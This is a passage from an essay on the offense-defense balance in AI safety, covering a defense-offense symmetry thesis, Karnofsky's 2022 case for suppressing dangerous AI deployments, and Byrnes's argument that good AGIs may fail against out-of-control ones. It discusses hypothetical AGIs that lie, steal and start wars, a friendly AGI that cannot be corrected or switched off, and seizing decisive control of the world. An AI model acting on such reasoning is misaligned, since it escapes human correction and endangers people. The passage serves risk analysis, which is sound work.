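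*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* raises a different difficulty. To protect the world indefinitely without harming humanity's prospects, a defensive AI would need broadly all the abilities of the AIs it defends against. It might need them at a higher or lower level, and might need others as well. If this is right, weak AI can't protect people from strong AI, and Alder has to build a model capable of causing a catastrophe before it can prevent one.

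The essay's main reason is that attackers and defenders have to understand the same things. Finding flaws in a hospital's software takes the same knowledge whether the aim is to exploit them or fix them. Parts of a very unequal conflict can also be equal, as when an occupying army and a guerrilla force both need soldiers who can win a firefight.

The essay also gives a good counterexample. An attacker has to find only one flaw, but a defender can rule out a whole category of flaws without finding any of them, as with formally verified software. Respirators similarly protect against many pathogens without anyone having to identify them. The author's comments on *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* compare the thesis to the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain power. That assumption suggests that defenders with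 more resources could succeed with abilities equal to the attacker's, while the thesis suggests that they need at least equal abilities. The author suspects that neither is entirely right.

The thesis seems too strong when applied to blocking an attack early. A company can refuse to ship DNA to an unlicensed customer without knowing how to design a pathogen. The thesis is more convincing for unfamiliar DNA sequences and unknown routes to catastrophe, since someone has to recognize the danger before an attacker exploits it. Building a model that can do this is itself risky, because an attacker could steal it or it could turn out to be misaligned.

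### If no blocking point is good enough

In 2022, Karnofsky considered a scenario in which dangerous AI would cause catastrophic damage even if safe AI had several times its resources. He concluded that careful developers could then no longer rely on their lead and would have to find a way to stop nearly all dangerous deployments. He imagined an international agency advising governments to suppress AI development, by force if necessary, either everywhere or in the most dangerous settings. He noted that governments had suppressed dangerous technologies before, including chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer.

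He did not think governments should impose heavy restrictions at the time, but he wanted people to prepare for the possibility. He worried that a badly handled warning would lead a government to deploy its most advanced AI before its rivals could. He thought careful developers might, as a last resort, have to consider deploying a system that carried a real risk of catastrophe, if the alternative was to let others deploy more dangerous ones.

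Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, was more pessimistic about defense. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Byrnes argued that in many scenarios good AGIs would fail to protect the world from bad ones, because attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them act, and their resources are limited. He doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. A comment by Max Ra on Byrnes's series about brain-like AGI lists other advantages for an out-of-control AGI. It can lie, steal and start wars, and it doesn't have to get people with different views to cooperate.

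Byrnes considered three extreme remedies, and thought it unlikely that anyone would carry them out successfully:

- Someone could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. This would remove the attackers, but it would require very intrusive monitoring and could start a war.
- People could rely on a friendly AGI that they can't correct or switch off. It wouldn't have to wait for human approval, but a mistake in its goals could be permanent.
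- The world could build an enormous defense system after an AGI had caused a disaster. Political support would be easier to find by then, but only if the first disaster left enough people and institutions to build it.

His argument is strongest where an attack can be blocked only late, as with a pathogen after release. It is weaker where a simple measure works early, or where one owner can fix a flaw for nearly every user, as Mozilla can. Good AGIs could fail in many scenarios without failing in most, and how often they would fail probably depends on how much protection people have built beforehand.

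*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that if nobody takes decisive action, more and more people might have AGIs that obey them and can improve themselves, so the number of possible attackers would keep growing. A reader of that essay pointed out that "decisive action" can mean either taking control of the world forever or preventing anyone else from doing so for the foreseeable future. Preventing others might be much easier, and it would give less power to whoever did it.

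Even a limited ban could make things worse if careful developers obeyed it and reckless ones did not. Suppose that without a ban there would be 20 reckless deployments in a decade, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 64 percent. A ban that prevented 18 of them would reduce the total to about 10 percent. But if the careful developers also lost their lead, each of the two remaining deployments might have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 51 percent. The ban would do more harm than good if that chance rose above 40 percent. Letting careful developers continue defensive work would therefore help a great deal, although reckless developers could then claim to be doing the same.

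*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, the essay from The Course Correct, argues that people trying to prevent catastrophes put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions that work with allies, investigate risks and reliably stop threats. In the example with two routes, the technology partly depends on such institutions. The ratio of 5 at DNA synthesis is useful only if every company screens its orders, and a better model can't make them do that.
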